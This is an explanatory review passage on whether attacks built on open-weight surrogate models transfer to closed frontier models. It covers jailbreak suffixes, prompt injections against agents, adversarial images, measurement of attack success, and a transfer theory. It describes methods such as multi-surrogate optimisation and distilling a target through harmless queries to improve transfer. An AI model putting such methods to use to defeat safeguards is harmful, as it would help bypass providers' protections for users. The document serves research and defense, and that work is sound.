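# Can Open-Weight Surrogates Be Used to Attack Closed Frontier Models?

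## What a surrogate attack is and what a closed model puts in its way

In a surrogate attack, the attacker prepares an attack on one AI model, the surrogate, and then uses it on another, the target. Anyone can download and study the surrogate, but outsiders can reach the target only through its provider's service. Most frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, are closed in this way. Researchers say an attack transfers when it works on a model it was not prepared on. If transfer were reliable, a person with a free model and enough computing power could work out in private how to defeat ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

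Attacks do transfer, but how often depends heavily on the kind of attack and the target. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) altered pictures using freely available image models, and ten commercial models then described the pictures as the attackers wished in 77.1% of cases on average. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) took text that had hijacked a small open model and tried it on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it worked less than 2% of the time. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) calls the transfer of jailbreaks "highly inconsistent".

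### Open and closed access

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. An attacker who has the weights can inspect every intermediate calculation and compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. With gradients, the attacker can treat the search for an attack as an optimisation problem, and can run it on their own machine, where no provider can monitor or stop it.

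An outsider can only send a closed model requests and read its responses, which sometimes include extras such as the probability of each word. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses "white-box" for attacks with full knowledge of a system, "black-box" for attacks with little or none, and "gray-box" for cases in between, such as when an attacker knows a model's design but not its weights. The report describes open-weight models as a feasible route to attacking closed systems, because some attacks built with full access to one model also work on others.

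It is less clear how much the gradients themselves contribute. On the open model Qwen3-4B, Hofer and colleagues found that a search that picked its candidate changes at random did about as well as a gradient-guided one. At least for attacks on agents, an attacker may gain more from unlimited private trials than from the gradients.

### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers first observed transfer in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify a picture by altering it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers now call such a picture an adversarial image. Many of these images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data, so the alterations could not all have depended on accidents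 of one network's training.

Early success rates already varied as widely as today's. In tests on handwritten digits with six small models, images altered to fool one model also fooled another between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair. Images altered to fool the larger of two similar networks fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, but those altered to fool the smaller one fooled the larger 6.6% of the time. Random noise fooled neither network, even when it was stronger than the alterations.

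Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, gave the effect a formal definition. Let *f* be the surrogate, *f′* the target and *X* a set of ordinary inputs. For each input *x*, the attacker works out an alteration δ on *f* alone. Transferability is then the number of inputs in *X* for which

*f′*(*x*) ≠ *f′*(*x* + δ),

that is, for which the alteration changes the target's answer. Papernot and colleagues measured this across several families of digit classifiers. Decision trees were the most exposed, with 47% to 89% of the altered inputs from other families fooling them. Deep neural networks resisted best, at 0.8% to 38%. The team then attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered inputs.

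In 2023 Zou and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They used open models to optimise text suffixes by automated search, and these suffixes also got past the refusals of commercial chatbots. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies of vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Both studies looked for altered images that would make one such model comply with harmful requests and then do the same to another. Neither found any, although ordinary adversarial images and text jailbreaks had both transferred before.

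### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and misread images

That failure is easier to understand once the word "attack" is broken up, because studies use it for outcomes that have little in common.

- A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. The attacker is the user.
- A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and meant to make the agent act against its user. (An agent is a model that can use tools, for instance to send messages or move money.) The attacker is a third party, and the user is usually the victim.
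- A misread image is a picture altered so that a model gets its content wrong. The model need not break any rule. It may simply describe a market scene that is not there.

Hofer and colleagues remark that people often conflate jailbreaks with prompt injections. A jailbreak has to overcome refusal training and still leave the model coherent enough to give a useful answer, whereas an injection has to make an agent call a particular tool with the correct details, often in the middle of another task. An attack meant to make a model misread an image only has to produce a wrong description.

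Success at one of these is therefore weak evidence of success at the others. Nie and colleagues report a 77.1% rate of misdescription, which doesn't estimate how often the same ten models would help with a forbidden request. Misdescription can itself do harm, though. Nie and colleagues also got unsafe images past content moderation.

Success rates vary widely even among image attacks. *JECA^2* (2026) studies images meant to mislead models that judge whether a picture is fake. Its attack reached 38.5% when transferred from one specialised open detector to another, but only 11.9% to 18.2% on closed general-purpose models. The paper describes the closed-model result as limited transfer and does not claim a strong practical attack.

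### Attacks with and without queries to the target

In a pure transfer attack, the attacker finishes preparing the attack before sending anything to the target. A query-based attacker instead tries inputs on the target and adjusts them based on its responses. The image attack by Nie and colleagues is pure transfer because they prepared their images without querying any of the commercial models.

In the famous early attack on Amazon and Google, Papernot and colleagues sent each service 800 inputs and trained a surrogate to imitate the answers, so the surrogate was partly a copy of the target. Other attacks use a surrogate trained without the target's answers. Vassilev and colleagues classify both designs as transferability, so the term alone doesn't tell a reader which one a study used. The difference matters when the question is what someone can do to a closed model using only a downloaded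 one.

Hofer and colleagues ran both types of attack against GPT-5. Injections optimised on open models and then replayed against GPT-5 succeeded less than 1% of the time, while a search that used GPT-5's own responses succeeded 4.7% of the time. Access to the target probably helped, but part of the gap may come from the style of attack, because the replayed injections contained strings of near-gibberish while the search used readable messages. GPT-5 itself wrote those messages in the role of attacker. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them instead, the same search succeeded only 0.4% of the time.

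### The model and the service around it

A closed model also sits behind an API layer, which is everything the provider places between the user and the model. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which other software sends requests.) Vassilev and colleagues list measures this layer can include. Safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs, can stop an exchange. The provider can also reword incoming text, log activity, verify identities, ban accounts, cap the number of requests and withhold details such as word probabilities.

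An attack prepared on a downloaded model has not been tested against any of these defenses. When it fails against a live service, the model may have refused or a filter may have blocked it, and an outsider may not be able to tell which. A published failure is therefore evidence about the service as a whole on the date of the test. These defenses also affect the two types of attack differently. A cap on requests hampers someone who needs hundreds of responses to refine an attack, but does little against someone who arrives with a finished one. Bans and account reviews take time, so a short academic test may end before they could have any effect.

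### How studies count success

Nearly every study reports an attack success rate, but studies calculate it in several different ways. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviews well-known jailbreak papers and concludes that many of their comparisons are not valid.

Attack success rates are hard to compare partly because their units differ. A rate can be a share of attempts, or a share of test items such as forbidden requests or agent tasks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people tried prompt injections on 13 models. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but they succeeded at least once on 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours (35%). The lower figure estimates how often a single try gets through, and the higher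 one is closer to what a crowd of persistent attackers can eventually find. Similarly, the query-based search against GPT-5 succeeded in 4.7% of attempts, but at least once on 30% of the task pairs.

Repetition raises the per-item rate by arithmetic alone. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, that comes to 98%. The figure of 392 is from an earlier paper, which reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on Llama 2, an open model from 2023. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 89% was based on the best of 392 responses per request and the 31% on a single response. They also sent a smaller Llama 2 model a set of supposedly harmful requests fifty times each, without any jailbreak, and counted at least one success on 83% of them.

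The judge is the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. A keyword check looks for stock refusal phrases and counts any response without them as a success. Angell and colleagues object that this doesn't test whether the response contains anything harmful or relevant. They use a stronger judge, a language model that scores how much real help each response gives. They take ten responses per prompt and report the average and best scores separately.

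An invented example shows how much the results of these choices can differ. A tester sends a model five forbidden requests, twice each, and gets ten responses.

| Request | First try | Second try |
|---|---|---|
| A | Real harmful help | Off-topic text |
| B | Refusal | Real harmful help |
| C | Off-topic text | Refusal |
| D | Refusal | Off-topic text |
| E | Off-topic text | Refusal |

The attack succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, or 20%, under a strict judge. Counted by request with a keyword check, it succeeded on 5 of 5, or 100%, because every request got at least one response without a refusal.

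Better judges make mistakes as well. If α is the true success rate, the rate a study can expect to measure is

(share of real successes the judge passes) × α + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems, both with α at 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems. The formula implies that judge errors inflate the measured rate most when true success is rare, as it often is on closed models. If a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 5% of failures, an attack that truly works 1% of the time would score almost 6%.

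Such errors are common in practice. Hofer and colleagues used a language-model judge to guide their query-based search, and only 29.4% of the attacks on GPT-5 that it scored as successful had worked. The study's published success rates do not depend on the judge, because the team checked directly whether the email had been sent or the money had been moved.

An attack's success rate should also be compared with a baseline, the result with no attack. For one set of 160 "harmful" requests, Chouldechova and colleagues note baselines of 31% to 52%, depending on the model. Many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Image studies can use random noise as the comparison. In *JECA^2*, noise alone scored 2.7%, so the attack's 11.9% to 18.2% on closed models is a weak but real effect.

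Researchers running a transfer study must also choose which attacks to send to the target. Hofer and colleagues replayed only injections from optimisation runs that had already succeeded on the surrogate, so their figure of under 2% leaves out every run that failed there. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model in the contest, and 2.5% of them succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. That is five times the success rate against Opus in the contest itself, and the set included attacks that people had originally found on Opus.

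## Experiments between open models

Researchers who use open-weight models as both surrogate and target run both models themselves, so they know that no hidden filter has affected their results. They can also choose pairs that differ in one respect, such as size or training data. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) discusses closed models only briefly, because OpenAI might have patched its models against such attacks without announcing it, and outsiders did not know which filters it ran.

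These experiments can show which properties of an attack and of the two models make transfer more likely, but they leave out the whole API layer, so they can't measure how often an attack would succeed against a live service. They are also limited to models that a research group can run. Every model in the three main studies dates from 2024 or earlier, and most have fewer than 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

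### Optimised suffixes on 13 chat models

The 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues led many people to believe that an optimised suffix found on one model would usually work on others. Meade and colleagues tested this on a wider range of targets. They used three sets of surrogates that had produced transferable suffixes in the 2023 work, all made up of Vicuna and Guanaco, early chat models built on Meta's Llama. For each set, they prepared three suffixes and tried them on 13 open models with 25 harmful requests.

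Some of the 13 models answered harmful requests even without an attack, so the team reported a gain instead of a plain success rate:

gain = (share of requests answered harmfully with the suffix) − (share answered harmfully without it),

with negative values set to zero. Llama Guard, an open safeguard classifier, judged the answers. It flags harmful text whether or not the text is relevant to the request, so a gain does not always mean that the attacker got useful help.

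Six of the models, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had been trained for safety with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers instead of only good answers to imitate. The mean gain on all six was close to zero for every set of surrogates. Results on the other seven varied. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat, Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, while OpenChat-3.5 resisted them. Two other automated attacks, one of which produces fluent text, transferred just as inconsistently.

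Vicuna and Guanaco might have been poor surrogates for better-defended models, so the team also prepared suffixes on the six resistant models, singly and in pairs. None of these nine surrogate sets produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Suffixes did not transfer even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, in either direction.

The failure of suffixes to transfer from the 13B version of Llama 2 to the smaller one is weak evidence that the two models have different weaknesses, because the suffixes barely worked on the 13B version itself. They raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. When the team used both versions together as surrogates, two of the three resulting suffixes got no harmful answers from either.

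### Why the 2023 result looked stronger

Meade and colleagues had used a more varied set of requests than Zou and colleagues, a classifier instead of a keyword check as the judge, and a longer list of targets. To find out which change mattered, they repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original judge and a random sample of its original requests. They tested the suffixes on 388 requests not used in the search, and counted the best of three suffixes for each model.

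On the four models both teams tested, the rates were similar to those of 2023. The same suffixes did not transfer at all to Llama 2 7B, for which Zou and colleagues had published no transfer result. Meade and colleagues attribute the difference between the two papers to the range of models each covers, not to the judge or the requests. Their reasoning about the judge holds up well, because a keyword check tends to overcount successes and should have revealed any transfer to Llama 2 that the stricter classifier missed.

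The reproduction is based on few models, though. Three of the four matching models (Guanaco-7B and the two Vicunas) were also surrogates, so only the fourth, MPT-7B-Chat, tested transfer to a new model. The team also reproduced the 2023 transfer to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and saw little transfer to GPT-4.

### What made some targets resistant

The pattern across the 13 models suggests that preference optimisation protects against transferred suffixes. However, the six resistant models also differed from the rest in their developers, training data and amount of human testing. In one comparison that changed only the training method, Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model twice on the same safety data, once by imitation and once by preference optimisation. The search broke both versions about equally fast and to a similar degree. They suspect the model was too small or the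 data too limited for preference optimisation to work properly. The experiments therefore don't establish which part of the training made some heavily safety-trained models resistant to these attacks.

A model's refusals of plain harmful requests were a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. The team fine-tuned a basic Llama 2 model on answers from the official chat version, and the copy then refused such requests almost as reliably as the preference-optimised models. But the attack succeeded on the copy within the first few steps of the search, when it had not yet worked at all on the official version.

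Resistance also depends on the attack. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that a different search raised the average transfer rate from 18.4% to 50.3% of requests when attacks developed on Llama 3 were tried on seven targets, two of them closed. The gap between weak and strong targets remained, with rates above 80% on weak open models but only 21% on Llama 2 and 11% on Gemma, the most resistant open models. The near-zero gains that Meade and colleagues measured on resistant models were therefore partly due to the search they used.

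### Altered images on more than 40 vision-language models

The results for images were even more lopsided. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the two unsuccessful searches that Gupta and colleagues cite. The team attacked and tested more than 40 open vision-language models, which have a vision component that turns a picture into numbers, a language model that writes the answer, and a small connector between the two. Most of the models came from a collection whose developers had combined different components in different ways, and the team built 18 more. This let them check whether models that shared a component also shared weaknesses.

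The team found no sign that altered images could transfer jailbreaks between models. An image always jailbroke the model that the team had prepared it on, but had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same vision component or the same language model. Safety training of the language model made no visible difference to transfer or to how quickly the image jailbroke the model it was prepared on.

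In earlier work on image classifiers, attackers often improved transfer by optimizing an image against several surrogates at once. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three mixed groups of eight models, optimizing one image for each group. This took about as long as optimizing against a single model. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, even on requests that weren't used in the optimization, but none worked on any model outside its group.

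The team then looked for transfer between models that started out identical and differed in one detail of training, since transfer should be easiest there. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were.

| How the target differed from the attacked model | Harmful-response score on the target |
|---|---|
| No difference (the attacked model itself) | about 87.5% |
| Additional training data | 40–60%, up from about 15% |
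| Three passes through the training data instead of one | about 40%, against about 30% without an attack |
| A separate first stage of training for the connector | no transfer |

The image soon stopped working even on later versions of the same model. The best result from a single surrogate was the partial transfer in the second row, which required a target with the same components and starting point, and overlapping data.

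Attacking more models at once did help when they were all this close to the target. When the team attacked eight near-copies of a target together, the score on the target rose almost to its maximum, except for the model with the extra training stage, which still resisted the attack. The surrogates have to be very closely related to the target, though, and an outsider would rarely have eight near-copies of a closed frontier model.

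Schaeffer and colleagues offer two possible explanations, neither of which they tested directly. The first is that the way picture information enters the language model may matter more than the components on either side. The extra training stage in effect gives the connector a different starting point, and this alone was enough to prevent transfer. The second is that there are so many possible images that a search may always find one that works on exactly the models under attack and no others. By the paper's rough count, there are about 10^2,000,000 possible images of the size used, compared with at most about 10^100 suffixes of the usual length. The second explanation would also account for why attacking eight models together succeeded as quickly as attacking one.

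Text jailbreaks did transfer between models in this collection. Gupta and colleagues attacked 16 of them with text alone, and transfer was apparently stronger between models that shared a language model. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that some image jailbreaks also transfer, both between models and between harmful requests. Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that preparing the images differently might have changed their findings significantly.

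### A measure of similarity between models

Schaeffer and colleagues reported that transfer needed "highly similar" models, but they had no definition of similarity. Angell and colleagues used a measure that anyone with both models' weights can calculate. It counts two models as similar if the same prompts are close to each other in both models' internal representations.

The team gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal representation of each one, a long list of numbers from one of the model's later layers. For every prompt they then found the 100 other prompts whose representations lay nearest. Let *G* be the set of all pairs of a prompt and one of its neighbours in the first model, and *G′* the same set in the second. The similarity of the two models is

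|*G* ∩ *G′*| / |*G* ∪ *G′*|,

the number of pairs found in both sets divided by the number found in at least one. It runs from 0, where the models agree on no neighbours, to 1, where they agree on all of them. A similarity of 0.28 means that the models agree on about 44 of the 100 neighbours of an average prompt, and 0.42 means about 59. If the neighbours were random, they would agree on about one. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure doesn't depend on how either model handles refusals.

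Angell and colleagues compared 20 open models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 known jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to get 10,329 inputs, and collected ten responses to each input from every model. For nearly one input in five, the ten responses ranged from the lowest possible score to the highest, so a study that samples only one response can easily miss a success.

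A jailbreak's strength on the surrogate was its average score over the ten responses. The jailbreak counted as a success on the target if the best of the target's ten responses scored at least half the maximum score. To measure how well strength on the surrogate predicted success on the target, the team calculated the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the surrogate than a randomly chosen one that failed. A value of 0.5 means that the surrogate predicts success no better than chance, and 1 means that every successful jailbreak was stronger on the surrogate than every failed one.

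The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs, which the team reduced to 190 comparisons by averaging the two directions. No pair with high similarity had weak transfer on this measure. Some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so similarity looks sufficient for shared weaknesses but not necessary. The relationship between similarity and transfer was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and the team takes this as a sign that it strengthens with scale. However, only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of them are successive 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

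This finding suggests that jailbreaks rank in a similar order of danger on similar models, but it provides little information about how often attacks work. A target could score close to 1 even if only 1% of the inputs worked on it, provided that those inputs were also the strongest ones on the surrogate.

### Training a surrogate to resemble its target

A correlation between similarity and transfer does not show that similarity causes transfer. Two models from one developer, for instance, are likely to share both their representations and their safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to make surrogates more similar to a target. They sent the target only harmless requests and trained the surrogates on its answers, a form of distillation.

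Similarity rose in all three pairs tested. With Gemma 2 27B as the target and Qwen 2.5 14B as the surrogate, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Transfer also rose in all three pairs, both for the fixed collection of jailbreaks and for new attacks prepared on the retrained surrogates.

For the fixed collection of jailbreaks, the increase means that the retrained surrogate better predicted which ones would work on the target. The jailbreaks themselves stayed the same, so they did not become more effective. For the new attacks, the increase means that they worked better on the target than attacks prepared on the original surrogate, which is the stronger evidence that retraining produced more transferable attacks.

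It is less certain that the gain in similarity caused the rise in transfer. Similarity climbed early in training and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same pattern. The authors attribute this to having measured similarity at a single layer. Retraining may also have brought the two models closer in ways that the measure misses. The experiment covered only three pairs of models, with one training run for each and one type of new attack, which is little evidence to generalise from. When the team trained a small Llama model on answers from a larger one, their similarity barely changed, probably because the two already had so much in common.

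The result matters for closed models because harmless answers are what their providers sell. An attack that uses these answers is no longer a pure transfer attack and is closer to the 2016 attack on Amazon and Google. All three of Angell and colleagues' targets were open models, so their experiment did not test whether a provider's API defenses would detect someone collecting answers in bulk.

### Similarity and robustness in a 2026 replication

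Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, tested transfer between open models again as groundwork for a defense. They prepared optimised suffixes on 20 models, with 100 harmful requests for each, and sent the whole collection to several targets. On Mistral 7B, 36.6% of the attacks succeeded. On Llama 3 8B, the same attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. (Both figures include the attacks that the team had prepared on the target itself.)

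The choice of surrogate made less difference than the choice of target. Between 23% and 47% of suffixes from other models worked on Mistral, depending on the surrogate, while at most 5% worked on Llama 3. On NeuralChat, between 60% and 82% worked from every surrogate. This supports the view of Meade and colleagues that whether a study finds transfer depends largely on which targets it tests. Although the paper is recent, its models also date from 2023 and 2024.

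The evidence on similarity is more mixed. The team used four measures, and the main one compares how two models arrange a set of harmful prompts relative to one another. Within families of related models, greater similarity went with more transfer, with a rank correlation of +0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1. Between families, greater similarity went with slightly less transfer, with a correlation of −0.34 on the main measure and negative values on the other three.

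Even the +0.91 correlation may overstate the relationship. It comes from 26 pairs, 15 of them within the Mistral family, whose members are almost identical on this measure and include some very easy targets. Ten more come from a group of Llama-like models that are less alike and include the resistant Llama 3. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect the difference between an easy family and a harder one. The team also excluded Hermes-2, a Mistral relative whose results did not fit. Including it lowers the correlation to +0.78.

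These findings do not directly contradict those of Angell and colleagues. A raw success rate depends heavily on the target's robustness, while a measure based on rankings mostly removes that effect. The two teams also used different prompts to measure similarity, and one tested only suffixes while the other tested 33 strategies. Together, the studies suggest that similarity helps predict which attacks carry over and that the target's robustness helps predict how many do.

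The defense also helps test whether shared representations cause transfer. Wertheizer and colleagues retrained five models so that each represented harmful requests differently from some other model, and transferred attacks then succeeded at most 1.1% of the time. This does not prove that shared representations cause transfer, because transfer to Mistral still fell to zero when the team left out the part of the training that reduced similarity. The rest of the training, which pushes the model towards refusing, was enough by itself. Reducing similarity made the refusals more selective. Without that part, the model refused 32 percentage points more of the harmless but sensitive-sounding requests in a standard test, compared with 4 points more under the full method.

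### Why transfer can work in one direction only

A similarity score is the same whichever of two models is the surrogate, so it can't explain the common cases where attacks transfer from A to B but not from B to A. Suffixes prepared on Hermes-2 worked on NeuralChat 75% of the time, while those prepared on NeuralChat worked on Hermes-2 only 13% of the time. In a small-scale comparison, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, also found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B, the more strongly safety-trained model, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 3B than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama.

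To look for an explanation, Ball and colleagues prepared 10,000 suffixes on each of four small open models and examined how the suffixes affected the models' internal activations. Their analysis relies on a refusal direction, which other researchers had identified earlier. Researchers calculate it by averaging a model's activations over many harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. A model is more likely to refuse when its activations lie further along this direction.

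The best predictor of a suffix's success on new requests was how far it moved the activations back along this direction, away from refusal. A one-standard-deviation increase in that shift multiplied the odds of success by about 4 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2, with the other two models in between. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one mattered much less, explaining under 5% of the variation on every model.

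Most of this analysis concerns transfer between requests on a single model. The team analysed transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen. The shift away from refusal again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but there were too few successes from Qwen to Llama to find any pattern. The results fit the idea that a suffix strong enough to overcome a well-defended model is more than strong enough to overcome a weaker one, but one pair of small models isn't enough to establish it.

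### Fine-tuned copies and larger relatives

Many deployed models are fine-tuned versions of an open model, which can then serve as a very closely related surrogate. *One Leak Away* and *Snare* differ on how much fine-tuning protects these models. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that a simple predictor, using only the internal representations of Llama 2 7B, predicted with about 75% accuracy which jailbreaks would succeed on an unseen fine-tuned descendant. Fine-tuning had evidently preserved much of the original's pattern of weaknesses. In *Snare* (2026), by contrast, suffixes that worked well on three original models failed entirely on lightly adapted copies. *Snare* concerns a defense, so its result may not generalize to copies adapted for ordinary purposes.

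Hofer and colleagues tested transfer within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, released in 2025, the newest models in this line of research. They took prompt injections that had succeeded on the 4-billion-parameter model and replayed them against larger ones. The success rate fell only gradually as model size increased. The injections still worked 24% to 30% of the time on the largest model, which has 235 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as the surrogate. They worked about 22% of the time on a version of that model trained to reason at length. Meade and colleagues found far less transfer between two sizes of Llama 2, but they were testing attacks meant to overcome refusal, which is a different task from hijacking an agent.

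## A mathematical account of when attacks carry over

In the last section, text attacks sometimes worked across open models, but images optimised to jailbreak one model hardly ever worked on another. In October 2025, Gupta and colleagues proposed that the difference depends on where an attack acts. An input-space attack changes what goes into a model, such as words or pixels, while a representation-space attack changes the intermediate numbers the model computes. They argue that input-space attacks can transfer between models, but representation-space attacks can transfer only if the two models' internal numbers are aligned.

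Outsiders can only use input-space attacks on a closed model. But Gupta and colleagues argue that an altered image can behave like a representation-space attack even though it is an input, so the theory of representation-space attacks is still relevant to closed models.

### Two models with the same answers and different insides

The proof uses a very simple model. Let *x* be an input and *φ*(*x*) the model's internal representation of it, a list of *H* numbers. The model's output is a single score,

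*f*(*x*) = *w* · *φ*(*x*),

where *w*, the readout, is another fixed list of *H* numbers, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The score can stand for how strongly the model leans towards a harmful answer.

A second model can give the same scores with different numbers inside. Let *Q* be a rotation in *H* dimensions (strictly, an orthogonal matrix, which may also include a reflection) and *Q*ᵀ the reverse rotation. The second model stores *Q*ᵀ*φ*(*x*) and reads it with *Q*ᵀ*w*. Rotating two lists in the same way leaves their dot product unchanged, so the second model's score is

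*f̃*(*x*) = (*Q*ᵀ*w*) · (*Q*ᵀ*φ*(*x*)) = *w* · *φ*(*x*) = *f*(*x*).

Suppose an attacker changes the input from *x* to *x* + δ. The two models agree on every input, so *f̃*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x* + δ) and the attack has the same effect on both.

Now suppose the attacker adds a list of *H* numbers, *d*, to the internal representation. The first model's score changes by *w* · *d*, and the second model's by (*Q*ᵀ*w*) · *d*, which equals *w* · (*Qd*). These are generally different. If the attacker may only add a list of length ε, the most damaging choice points along the readout, *d* = ε*w*/‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. It raises the first model's score by ε‖*w*‖. The transfer ratio *R* is the change in the second model's score divided by the change in the first's:

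*R* = *w* · (*Qw*) / ‖*w*‖².

*R* is the cosine of the angle between *w* and *Qw*. At *R* = 1 the attack does full harm to the second model, at *R* = 0 it does none, and below 0 it makes the second model safer. In two dimensions, a rotation of 60 degrees gives *R* = 0.5, 90 degrees gives 0, and 180 degrees gives −1.

### The transfer ratio for a random rotation

Gupta and colleagues assume that every rotation is equally likely. *Qw* then points in a completely random direction, and *R* behaves like one coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in *H* dimensions. The squares of the *H* coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*H*. *R* therefore has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/*H*, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. For large *H*, its average size, ignoring the sign, is about

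√(2 / (π*H*)),

and the chance that its size reaches some value *t* between 0 and 1 is at most

2 exp(−(*H* − 1)*t*² / 2).

Many language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have an *H* of 4,096. The expected size of *R* is then about 0.012, so the attack keeps little more than 1% of its effect, and half the time that effect is in the wrong direction. The chance that the size of *R* reaches 0.1 is below 3 in a billion.

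The two formulas shrink at very different speeds, as a few other values of *H* show.

| *H* | Expected size of *R* | Upper limit on the chance that its size reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.050 | 56% |
| 1,024 | 0.025 | 1.2% |
| 4,096 | 0.012 | 3 in a billion |
| 16,384 | 0.006 | about 5 in 10^36 |

Each row has four times as many dimensions as the one before, but the expected size only halves because it falls as one over the square root of *H*. The chance of strong transfer, however, falls exponentially.

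### Tests on classifiers and language models

The team first attacked image classifiers. Changes to the image that were prepared on one classifier worked about as well, or slightly less well, on others. Changes to a classifier's internal layers were just as effective on that classifier but failed on others, even those with an identical architecture.

For language models, the team inserted optimised internal vectors ahead of a harmful request. These vectors take the place of words but don't correspond to real text, so nobody could type them into a chat window. The team tested eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, grouped by the length of the vectors they use. The vectors jailbroke the model they were optimised on but overwhelmingly failed on the others. However, the search was unstable and often found nothing that worked even on the first model. Gupta and colleagues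 acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about language models.

A companion experiment is more convincing because it changed the alignment of the representations. The team fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 closely related models. Internal vectors prepared on one of these models consistently worked on the others, often as well as on the original. To measure alignment, the team fed the same texts to two models and averaged the cosine between their internal representations. The average was above 0.9 for every pair of related models and below 0.05 for models from different developers. Representation-space attacks thus transferred between highly aligned models, as the theory predicts, although these models also have nearly everything else in common.

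### Text and images in vision-language models

The team tested text attacks on 16 open vision-language models by running the search on eight pairs of models and trying each resulting suffix on the other 14. Every suffix transferred to some of them, but success rates on individual unseen models ranged from 0 to 100%. The proof predicts perfect transfer only for models that agree on every input, so this spread measures how far real models are from that condition. The models received no images in these tests, so the experiment mostly tested the language models inside them.

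In the study by Schaeffer and colleagues, image attacks carried over far less well than text attacks. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the connector between the vision component and the language model. Each developer trains its own connector, so two models may place the same picture at different internal coordinates. Text does not pass through a connector. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the 2026 version of the paper, concludes that changes to an image point in unrelated directions in different models.

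This explanation goes beyond the proof. Pixels are inputs, so if two vision-language models computed the same function, an altered picture would affect both equally, however their connectors worked. The connectors can explain the failures only if they make the models respond differently to altered pictures, and only experiments can show whether they do.

Two of the team's experiments support this. In the first, the team compared the models' representations of 100 ordinary pictures at several stages. No two models had closely aligned representations just after the connector, but by the last layer of the language model, those built on the same language model had aligned representations again. In the second, the team skipped the connector and optimised attacks directly on its output values. These attacks transferred to other models, so the language models were apparently not what had stopped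 the image attacks from transferring.

The 2026 version suggests that mismatched components of this kind act as a natural defense. That is a guess for closed frontier models, because all the vision-language models tested had separate connectors, whereas most large frontier models, according to the 2025 version, learn to handle images and text together from the start. The theory also doesn't explain why the altered images of Nie and colleagues could change how ten commercial models described a picture. If images always behaved like representation-space attacks, those images should have failed too. Gupta and colleagues point out that successful image attacks often aim at one particular output, while theirs had to make a model obey any harmful request. They say it is unclear which differences matter.

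### Models that do not compute the same function

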